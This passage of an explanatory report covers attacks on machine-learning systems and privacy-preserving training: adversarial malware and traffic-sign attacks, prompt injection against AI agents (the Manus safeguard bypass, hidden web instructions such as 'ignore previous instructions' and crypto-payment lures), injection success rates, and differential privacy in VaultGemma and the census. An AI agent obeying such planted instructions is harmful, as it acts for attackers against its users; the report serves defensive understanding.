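The team then looked for a defence, assuming that Google would keep the model in Gmail private while the public version stayed online. Retraining the private model from a different random start cut the success rate of a ten-byte attack from 90% to 35%. But an attacker could recover much of that loss by training several models and finding changes that fooled all of them.

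Adversarial training against ten-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded nearly every time. Even a small loss of accuracy affects millions of Gmail users, and the team dropped the idea.

They had more success with a secret key. Before the private model reads a file, a weakened cipher scrambles the bytes with this key, and the model learns to recognise file types in their scrambled form. An attacker without the key can't work out how a change to the file will alter the model's input. He can train copies with his own keys, but each copy learns a different scrambling. Stronger scrambling made the model less accurate, so the team applied only one round of the cipher. When an attacker had trained 512 copies, attacks that changed 50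 bytes succeeded 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google put the defence into production.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to make the new model hard enough to attack that it was "no longer the weakest link", but they do not claim that it is robust. Nasr and Carlini, who both worked on the Gmail study, used a stricter standard in their 2025 re-test of language-model defences, where a defence failed if a well-funded attacker could break it. The looser standard makes sense for one component of a larger system, because attackers take the easiest way in. Once another way is easier than attacking the model, strengthening the model further adds little.

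To apply this standard, a company has to know how much effort each method of attack takes. The Gmail study measures this by the number of changed bytes, which the team concedes doesn't capture real effort, because malware with 1,000 changed bytes can work as well as malware with ten. The defence protects only against attackers who work from the public model. Someone who stole the private model and its key, or who could send Gmail a very large number of test files, might still succeed. The 20% figure comes from the people who designed the defence, although few researchers have more experience breaking such defences.

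### Stop signs and cars on sale

Researchers have long used road signs to show that adversarial examples work in the physical world. Stickers on a stop sign can prevent a model from recognising it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial image-classification system. Most later work attacked research models, and the few tests on real vehicles covered one car model each.

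Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent cars from brands that sell well in the US. They recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from the camera. Because manufacturers keep their models secret, they developed each attack against two publicly available ones. They tried the resulting stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs, depending on which signs each car could read. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks developed on one model and used on another.

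The remaining two combinations worked every time, both against the same car's stop-sign function. The original papers had reported carry-over rates of only 18.9% and 46.1% for those two attacks, so this product was easier to fool than the research models. The attack with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, so a manufacturer could infer very little about its own cars from a laboratory score.

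Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it for as little as one second, a feature that earlier research had overlooked. The sign stays in memory until the car has driven past it, even if it has been out of view for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool the model at every moment when it might detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign on only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. Memory helps an attack that makes a car detect a sign that isn't there, since one success is enough. An attack with a 10% chance of working at each of the ten moments would succeed on 65% of approaches.

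When the team recalculated results for published attacks to allow for memory, some success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full access to the model. But memory doesn't explain why results differed across the four cars. The car fooled by two attacks keeps detected stop signs in memory, while the only car that doesn't resisted all six attacks. Other differences between the manufacturers' models and research models must matter too.

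The tests took place in sunshine on a rooftop car park, at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign. At 25 mph it takes 4.5 seconds, so the camera has fewer chances to detect the sign and hiding it may be easier. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to its driver, which would not necessarily cause a collision. The team warned the maker of the vulnerable car. A criminal seems to have little reason to use stickers, because anyone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can take it down. Critics of this research expect attackers to use simpler methods of this kind.

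### An email that gives orders

An attacker can carry out prompt injection just by getting text into the model's input, for example through an email or a web page, without having a copy of the model or using any mathematics.

Manus, a commercial AI agent, can read a user's Gmail and act on what it finds. It had a safeguard that recognised malicious instructions in an email and warned the user. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs got past it. They noticed that the agent began to carry out instructions hidden in an email and stopped only when the safeguard judged them dangerous. They then disguised a simple test instruction so that the safeguard did not recognise it in time, and the agent ran it as program code before warning the user. The flaw has since been fixed. It is an example of a disclosed flaw rather than of recorded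 harm.

Constantin's *AI agent security* (July 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days, each in a different way. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The possible damage depends on what users let agents do. TechRadar cites a survey in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

### Why nobody promises a cure

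Software engineers have faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written website runs them. Engineers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats what a visitor typed as a command.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, whether the text came from its operator or from a stranger. He writes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". Developers can mark some text as data and train the model to give it less weight, but this only makes an attack less likely to work. He calls the model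 an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system with its own powers that outsiders may always be able to mislead. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may be a poor use for a language model.

OpenAI made a similar admission that month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In 2026 six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), advises organisations never to give agents broad access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many agents on sale do work that this advice rules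 out, such as managing a person's email.

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between two software developers. When a model reads something from an outside party, its permissions should drop to those of that party. While the bank's assistant reads an applicant's payslip, it should be able to do only what the applicant could do, so it couldn't approve a loan or open another customer's file. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so the applicant can't get around it with clever wording. The assistant could still report a false income, so the bank would have to check that figure against tax records.

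### How often the attacks work

Some developers publish attack success rates in system cards, which accompany new models. The table shows results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The security firm Gray Swan built the test, which gave the attacker up to 15 attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes most of the figures, and The Decoder gives the Opus 4.8 figure.

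| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Models have improved quickly. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, 33.6% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That test may have differed from the later one, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

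Repeated attempts matter because an email costs almost nothing to send. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol worked 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts worked 20% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the rate for 15 attempts would be about 38%. The measured rate is lower probably because some of the tested situations are much easier to exploit than others. A criminal who finds the easy ones will succeed more often than the average.

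Attack success also depends on what the agent is doing. According to figures VentureBeat took from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on a coding agent failed in all 200 attempts. Against an agent that operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With extra safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded by the 200th.

In the browser, safeguards around the model made a larger difference. When Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker, the newest safeguards cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. With the same safeguards, the rate for the older Sonnet 4 was 2.0%, so it was safer than Opus 4.5 without safeguards.

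Anthropic reported no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. Attackers don't choose at random, and most of the defences in the 2025 re-test had near-zero attack success rates until someone designed an attack for them. Schneier, a security expert, says developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases, but that prevention "is impossible in the general case".

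Buyers have few published test results to compare. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use, while OpenAI gave a single score for one kind, measured with known attacks. Google published no such test for its Gemini 3 models. The table above therefore relies on a document from the company whose models perform best in it.

### What criminals have tried so far

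In April 2026 Google and the security company Forcepoint both published evidence of prompt injection on public websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that malicious cases in Google's scans rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no total. Google also found pranks and harmless requests, such as to write like a bird. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten hidden instructions that Forcepoint found on live sites, including ones to make a $5,000 payment, delete files or reveal a secret key.

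Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. However, Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggests some attackers share tools. Google's scan covered public web pages but not social media, and it could not have detected attacks sent by private email, the route in the cyber agencies' example.

In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites designed to make agents send cryptocurrency. Zscaler gave a test agent a wallet and ran the agent on 26 language models. The agent paid when running on four of them, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the amount requested on the site, so there is no confirmed victim. Zscaler suspects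 that the attacker kept the amounts to a few dollars to avoid fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. Victims may also overlook such small payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

Real attackers do exploit model weaknesses. The phishers who blurred logos in 2022 did so, and people now write web pages solely to mislead language models. The narrower claim that attackers don't compute gradients remains more plausible. Many of the instructions hidden in these pages are plain sentences, and some simply tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. For a company choosing defences, testing with plain language is therefore more urgent than testing with tiny numerical changes, at least for its language models.

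There is much less evidence of harm than of attempts. Criminals may be failing because newer models resist them, or because few agents can yet spend money without asking. Forcepoint points out that an agent that can send email or make payments is a more valuable target than one that only summarises pages. As users give agents more of these powers, hidden instructions that earn nothing today could become profitable without being changed.

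## Whether models can be trained privately and stay useful

Restricting an agent's permissions limits what an attacker can steal by hiding instructions in an email, but it doesn't address the text from the training data that a language model stores in its parameters and can reveal. Differentially private training provably limits this leakage. Google has used it to train a language model with a billion parameters, but that model is much weaker than an ordinary one of the same size, and the guarantee protects short passages of text rather than people.

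### What models give away

Researchers usually say that a model has memorised a passage if it continues it word for word when given the beginning. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes extracting near-verbatim copies of two whole books still in copyright, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tests covered only fourteen books and four commercial models. In most cases the output followed part of the first chapter and then diverged from the text.

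Memorisation also varies greatly from book to book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives results for 200 books and 14 models, based on how likely each model was to produce the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words). Many books left little trace in most models, but Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appear to have memorised most of several books. Because websites often copy and quote famous novels, these results show that a model can store a long text, but not that it will store a personal letter that appeared online once.

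Membership inference works less well on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks against models with up to a billion parameters. Given one passage from the training data and one from outside it, the attack picked out the training passage less than 70% of the time in practical settings, compared with 50% for guessing. An average can still hide a few badly exposed passages, as it did for images in the 2024 re-tests of privacy defences.

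### Clip, add noise, keep count

At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, here the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter changes. One odd example can pull the average gradient a long way, and so leave a visible mark on the model. The standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits that pull and hides what remains under noise. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, use a version that works like this:

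1. Choose a batch of examples at random.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
3. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, keeping its direction. This is called clipping.
4. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise, drawn from a bell curve, to every number in the result.
5. Adjust the parameters and repeat, while keeping account of the total privacy loss.

Suppose a model has two parameters and one example's gradient is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the limit on length is 1, clipping divides both numbers by 5 and gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. In a batch of 100, no example can then contribute more than 1/100 to the average, so a modest amount of noise can hide whether any one example was in the batch. Clipping also discards information, since the first gradient was ten times as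 long as the second before clipping and is only twice as long afterward.

Every training step reveals a little about the examples in its batch. If these privacy losses added up directly, a run of 100,000 steps with a total ε of 2 could allow an ε of only 0.00002 per step. The true total is much smaller than the sum because the losses vary at random and partly offset one another, and because each example is absent from most batches. A program called a privacy accountant computes the total, or the noise required for a chosen ε.

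### Why noise favours small models and large batches

The noise needed to hide one example depends mainly on the clipping limit, not the batch size, so doubling the batch roughly halves the noise's effect on the average gradient. The noise is a bigger problem in larger models because it is added to every parameter. Its total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while the maximum length of a clipped gradient stays the same.

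Google's VaultGemma, which has about a billion parameters, was trained on batches of about 518,000 passages. Before averaging, the noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit. After averaging over the batch, the noise across all parameters had a total length of about 0.04 times the limit. With a batch of 1,024, that length would have been about 19 times the limit, while the average gradient can be no longer than the limit itself. A smaller batch would need slightly less noise for the same ε because each passage would be used less often, but the reduction would be far too small to close that gap.

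McKenna and colleagues measured these trade-offs by training models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They used the results to build scaling laws, which predict how well a model will do for a given amount of computing, data and privacy. For training that uses 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. Ordinary models are usually trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while private models with ε between 1 and 10 typically need 1,000 to 100,000.

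For a given amount of data and a given privacy guarantee, more computing eventually stops helping. With one text from each of 100 million people and ε at 1, the gains largely end at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters, and further improvement requires more data or a weaker guarantee. McKenna and colleagues suggested that training a billion-parameter model well could take data from a billion people at an ε of about 10. Weakening the guarantee does not quickly restore normal training. Even at ε = 1,000, which has no practical value as a formal limit on membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like it does at ε = 1 than without privacy.

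### What VaultGemma can do

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives a guarantee with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion such units. Protecting sequences instead of people gave Google more units than there are people on Earth, which helps explain how it achieved a stricter ε than the earlier estimate.

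At ε = 2, seeing the model can raise an observer's confidence that a sequence was in the data from 50% to at most about 88%. The protection is much stronger for secrets that are hard to guess. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that differential privacy limits extraction of a secret only to the extent that the secret was already hard to guess. If a random four-digit PIN occurs in a single sequence, VaultGemma can raise an attacker's chance of guessing it in one try from 1 in 10,000 to about 7 in 10,000.

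The guarantee weakens when information recurs in the training data. In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but it can generally supply facts that many sequences contain. A person's home address may well occur in many. The guarantee also treats each copy of a document as a separate unit, and a document that appeared online once could enter the training data up to seven times because Google sampled its better sources more heavily.

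The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Google's model card lists the tests used in the comparison.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25% | 26.45% | 38.31% | – |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25% | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% |
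| HellaSwag (choosing a likely ending) | 25% | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50% | 68.00% | 77.37% | 70.51% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33% | 46.16% | 49.28% | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50% | 62.04% | 68.75% | 61.80% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | near 0% | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% |

The table leaves out a GPT-2 score of 39.78% on ARC-Challenge, which is higher than Gemma 3's and looks like a mistake. Sinha and McKenna describe VaultGemma as about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. That seems fair, though GPT-2, which was six years old, did better on two of the tests. The largest loss is in general knowledge, where VaultGemma correctly answered fewer than a third as many questions as Gemma 3.

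Comparing models of equal size also understates the disadvantage of private training. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips and processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. The same amount of computing would train an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Google's scaling law predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%.

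Weak general knowledge makes a model more likely to invent facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used a language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was trained before Wikipedia had articles on these topics. The checking model's verdicts sometimes differed from those of human judges, so the gaps between models are more reliable than the percentages.

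### Zero or 7.6%

Google also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. Researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, drawn evenly across sources, and compared its output with the next 50 tokens of each. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report that no output matched exactly or came within 10% of matching. Every earlier Gemma model had memorised some of its training text.

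Diwan, Wang and Alabi got a very different result in a 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They used the same lengths but chose 14,460 passages that a model was likely to have memorised. Each occurred at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text, and its opening had only one continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model trained on the same data, completed 10.9%, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B 10.7%. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

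The two results do not contradict the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. As with the customer who took out five loans, five copies of a passage raise ε fivefold, here from 2 to 10, where the guarantee is very weak. They also multiply δ by about 3,400. Che and colleagues prove that multiplying ε by the number of copies slightly overstates the possible memorisation, but with five copies at ε = 2 the difference is negligible. A calculation tailored to VaultGemma's training might give a better figure, but the technical report doesn't include one. Diwan and colleagues agree that Google never promised protection for repeated text.

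Some of the 7.6% may not be memorisation. A model that has read many software licences can complete a standard clause in one it has never seen. Diwan and colleagues did not test comparable passages from outside the training data, which would have shown how often this happens. They also could not confirm that Google had trained on the passages they did test. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B is similarly hard to interpret because Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters and is better at predicting text of any kind.

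In one example, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code that a program computes from a file, and produced the second half correctly. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is about 1 in 10²⁴, so the hash was almost certainly in the training data. If it had occurred in exactly five sequences, the privacy guarantee would have limited the chance of reproducing it to about 1 in 2.6 million. A success that unlikely would be surprising even with 14,460 passages to try, so the hash probably occurred in more than five sequences.

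Repetition doesn't fully explain why the two tests differ, however, because Google's sample should also have included repeated text. Finding no matches in a million random passages implies a true rate of at most about three per million. If VaultGemma completes 7.6% of passages like those in the workshop paper, such passages could have made up at most about one in 25,000 of those Google sampled. That is possible, because Google filters its data to reduce recitation, and a sample spread evenly across sources gives little weight to any single source full of copied text. Google could settle the matter by reporting memorisation by how often each passage occurs in the training data, with unseen passages for comparison.

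Diwan and colleagues also tested VaultGemma with 200 prompts such as "You can call Mark at", using ten common first names. Two outputs contained details that matched real people. The team does not count this as proof of memorisation, and a common name attached to a real employer could be a coincidence.

### Public pretraining, private fine-tuning

Few organisations will train a language model from scratch. The hypothetical bank could instead take a strong model that a company has trained on public text without privacy protection, and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts the model to the bank's own letters. Because the model was already trained on English, it has less to learn from the noisy updates of DP-SGD. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this approach to a tool that suggests code to programmers, with a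 company's own software as the private data. Google offers an open-source library for such work, JAX Privacy. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents it as a way for businesses to protect their fine-tuning data from extraction.

Ramesh and colleagues tested how much a model learns this way by fine-tuning GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Some covered AI products that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained, and others were new articles on science topics that its original training data partly covered. The table gives the share of the model's claims about these topics that were found to be correct.

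| GPT-J | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning helped only a little, and private fine-tuning lost most of that gain. Across AI topics, the difference between ordinary training and private training at ε = 16 was not statistically significant. A check by five graduate students suggests a larger loss. In the more accurate AI articles, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of the private model's at ε = 16. On science topics, the private model often did better on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, while getting more facts wrong, so a company that tracked only perplexity could miss the problem.

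In a smaller experiment, the team trained GPT-2 on invented facts and varied how often each one occurred. At ε = 30, the model learned a fact only if it occurred 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none. These thresholds won't hold for every model, since VaultGemma, which was trained with very large batches, can answer some trivia questions at ε = 2. But they show that a small private dataset is a poor way to teach a model facts.

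That may not matter much to the bank. It would want the model to learn the tone and layout of its letters, which thousands of examples share, and the model could look up a customer's balance in a database. Private training is meant to prevent the model from learning that balance from a single letter. Ramesh and colleagues also found no significant damage to GPT-J's existing knowledge.

The main objection is that public text also contains personal information. People post about their illnesses, and others post about them without their permission. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues point out that private fine-tuning doesn't erase what the original model memorised, so calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security. McKenna and colleagues add that developers often collect web text without explicit consent.

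This objection is strong against the label but weaker against the method. If the bank has chosen a suitable privacy unit, it can truthfully tell customers that the guarantee covers their letters. The guarantee doesn't cover a local newspaper's online article about a former customer's bankruptcy. If the original model has memorised that article, she was exposed before the bank used the model, though the bank may now give more people access to it.

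The bank could avoid most of the problem by starting from VaultGemma, and Google suggests fine-tuning it on health or financial data for this reason. But the bank would then have to accept a base model that barely beats guessing on harder science questions. A larger private model would make the choice easier, but none seems to have appeared by October 2026. Google Research has since published work on JAX Privacy and on the private analysis of chatbot use, and Sinha's talk in June 2026 still used VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining. A larger model trained to the same standard would probably need more data and computing, and VaultGemma's training already amounted to about four passes over its 13 trillion tokens.

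## What privacy protections in deployed products guarantee

VaultGemma's developers published its ε, its δ and its privacy unit, so outsiders can work out how much the model might reveal. Few companies that advertise private computation disclose as much. Some products described as "private" limit what a published result reveals about any one person, while others only hide data from the company or machine that processes it, and customers can't tell from the word alone which protection they are getting.

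### What a value of ε buys

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) describes pure differential privacy, in which δ is zero. With this guarantee, seeing the output multiplies an attacker's odds that a record is in the data by at most exp(ε). An attacker who starts at even odds can reach a confidence of at most exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)), which is 88% for ε = 2 and above 99.99% for ε = 10. For an attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion, the limits are 7% and 99.6%.

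Two products with the same ε may protect records to different degrees, because developers define the guarantee in different ways. Some define it by adding or removing one record, others by replacing one record with another. Annamalai and colleagues note that the same ε is typically about twice as strong under the replacement definition. This is because a replacement amounts to one removal and one addition.

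The privacy unit makes a larger difference. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) describes units ranging from a whole person or household down to a single event. A common compromise is the user-day, which covers everything one person does in a day. The privacy budget, which is the limit a company sets on total ε, then resets each day.

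Resetting the privacy budget each day weakens protection over time. Suppose the bank repeated the coin-toss survey every day for a month, with new tosses each time. A customer who had concealed a debt would say "yes" on about 22 or 23 of the 30 days, and one who had not would say it on about 7 or 8. The bank could tell them apart almost perfectly, because the daily ε of only 1.1 adds up to 33 over the month. One practitioner interviewed by Nanayakkara and colleagues said that a user-day guarantee "is going to eventually become vacuous" if an attacker can watch a user over time.

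The bank could avoid this added privacy loss by storing each customer's first noisy answer and repeating it, which works as long as the customer's true answer stays the same. It could also cap the total ε and stop asking once it reaches the cap. Privacy losses don't always add up. If the bank publishes one noisy count per county and each customer lives in only one county, the total ε is the largest ε used for any county, not the sum.

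### What companies disclose

Nobody knows how many products use differential privacy. A survey by Khavkin and Toch, cited by Nanayakkara and colleagues, found at least 42 deployments in papers and blog posts. Nanayakkara and colleagues, who work on the OpenDP project at Harvard, built a prototype public registry and entered 21 deployments from published documents. The registry has three levels of detail. Ten deployments had enough documentation for the fullest level, eight for the middle level, and three for only the lowest, which covers basic facts such as the product's name and purpose.

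The team then asked 16 practitioners to try the registry. Six of them saw risks in publishing the details of a deployment. One said that critics and regulators could use them against the company. Another pointed out that an entry reveals the company collects sensitive data, which customers may not have known. A third expected companies with weak settings to stay out if the registry made comparison easy. If that is right, the published deployments probably have stronger settings than the unpublished ones. The count of deployments is probably too low as well, since one participant knew of large companies that train models with differential privacy and don't report it.

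Five participants thought that disclosed examples from other organisations would help them persuade their own lawyers and managers. The registry could also spread bad choices, and two participants worried that people would copy whatever was popular. The team recruited all 16 participants through its professional contacts, and most were experts, so the interviews provide little evidence about companies that have never considered the method.

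*We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a data release whose confusing statement about its privacy unit led researchers to think the guarantee was weaker than claimed, until the people who made the release clarified it. The 12 experts interviewed for the paper agreed that deployers should publish ε, δ and the privacy unit, but agreed less on which values are normal. In September 2025 the start-up Oblivious launched a public registry alongside a proposal that NIST host it.

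### A census and an emoji keyboard

The US Census Bureau and Apple have both published enough about their privacy settings to compare them. The Bureau added noise to the 2020 census tables that states use to draw voting districts. Apple counts the emoji people type so that its keyboard can suggest them. The table compares the settings the Bureau announced in 2021 with those in Apple's overview of its system.

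| | 2020 census redistricting data | Apple's emoji counts |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds the noise | The Bureau, after collecting exact answers | Each phone, before it sends a report |
| Who sees the exact data | The Bureau | Nobody but the user |
| Privacy unit | A person, in the tables about people | One report, with at most one a day |
| ε | 17.14 for the tables about people, 2.47 for housing | 4 per report |
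| δ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| Budget over time | One release, though later tables from the same census add to the loss | Starts again every day |
| Exact figures released | State populations, among others | None |

The census has a larger ε than a single report from a phone, but the ε of daily reports adds up to more than the census's within five days. After three months, the longest Apple says it keeps the reports, the total is about 360. By then, the user's protection depends on Apple's promise to discard the identifiers that would link her reports, and ε doesn't measure whether Apple keeps that promise. However, Apple never receives her exact data, whereas the Bureau holds everyone's answers and the public has to trust it to guard them.

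An ε of 17.14 is too large for the formula to provide a reassuring guarantee. Desfontaines, a specialist in differential privacy, explains in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose its settings to keep the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, not to obtain a strong provable guarantee. The Bureau's case for the 2020 system therefore rests on tests of what attackers could recover from the tables.

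### The ban on noise

From 1990 to 2010, the US Census Bureau protected census data mainly by swapping details between records at random. When it tested the tables it had published, it found that it could reconstruct individual records, which federal law requires it to keep confidential. According to Desfontaines, differential privacy kept the data more useful than the other options that stopped this attack. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper question how serious the danger was, arguing that chance could explain much of the attack's apparent success.

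The new tables were less accurate than those of 2010, and their errors were easier to see. Alabama sued to block the method but dropped the case, and states drew their maps with the noisy data. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, also sued. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026) says the group wanted to keep the method out of the 2030 census and have the 2020 figures revised. Judges ruled that the group had sued too late, and its refiled case concerns a different technique.

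The lawsuits had not ended the use of noise, but on 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, issued an order banning it in all statistics from the Bureau and from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. According to the Data Foundation's neutral *DAO 216-26 Fact Sheet* (2026), the duty of confidentiality still applies. Statisticians should first try coarsening, which means publishing less detail, such as an age range instead of an age. As a last resort they may use suppression, which means leaving figures out.

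A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not answer a request for examples, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The Census Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine seats in Congress, so online claims that noise had moved political power to Democratic states by inflating their populations are wrong. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* traces the ban to those claims.

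The complaint about small areas has more substance. The Bureau has to choose between a detailed figure with some error and an exact figure for a larger group. Suppose a village has seven five-year-olds. If the Bureau adds noise, it might publish nine, and a school that relies on that figure will plan for two children too many. If it coarsens the data, it might publish that the whole county has 410 children aged five to nine, which is correct, but the school can't use it to estimate next year's intake.

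Exact figures also carry a risk, because anyone can subtract one from another. If one table shows 212 county residents in their sixties and another shows 211 of them living outside nursing homes, the remaining person is in a nursing home, and any further table on nursing-home residents may describe that person alone. To prevent this, statisticians have to coarsen or suppress many tables that look harmless individually. Salil Vadhan, who advised the Bureau on differential privacy and co-wrote the registry study, expects "very, very aggressive" cuts to the American Community Survey, a yearly survey with detailed questions on income, commuting and education.

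The APDU, an association of people who use public data, argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that small communities will lose most. Kansas alone has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. The document is advocacy, but it reports that even critics of the 2020 method have objected to the ban. John Abowd, who led the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy as its chief scientist, expects most political mapmakers to find coarsened redistricting data unusable.

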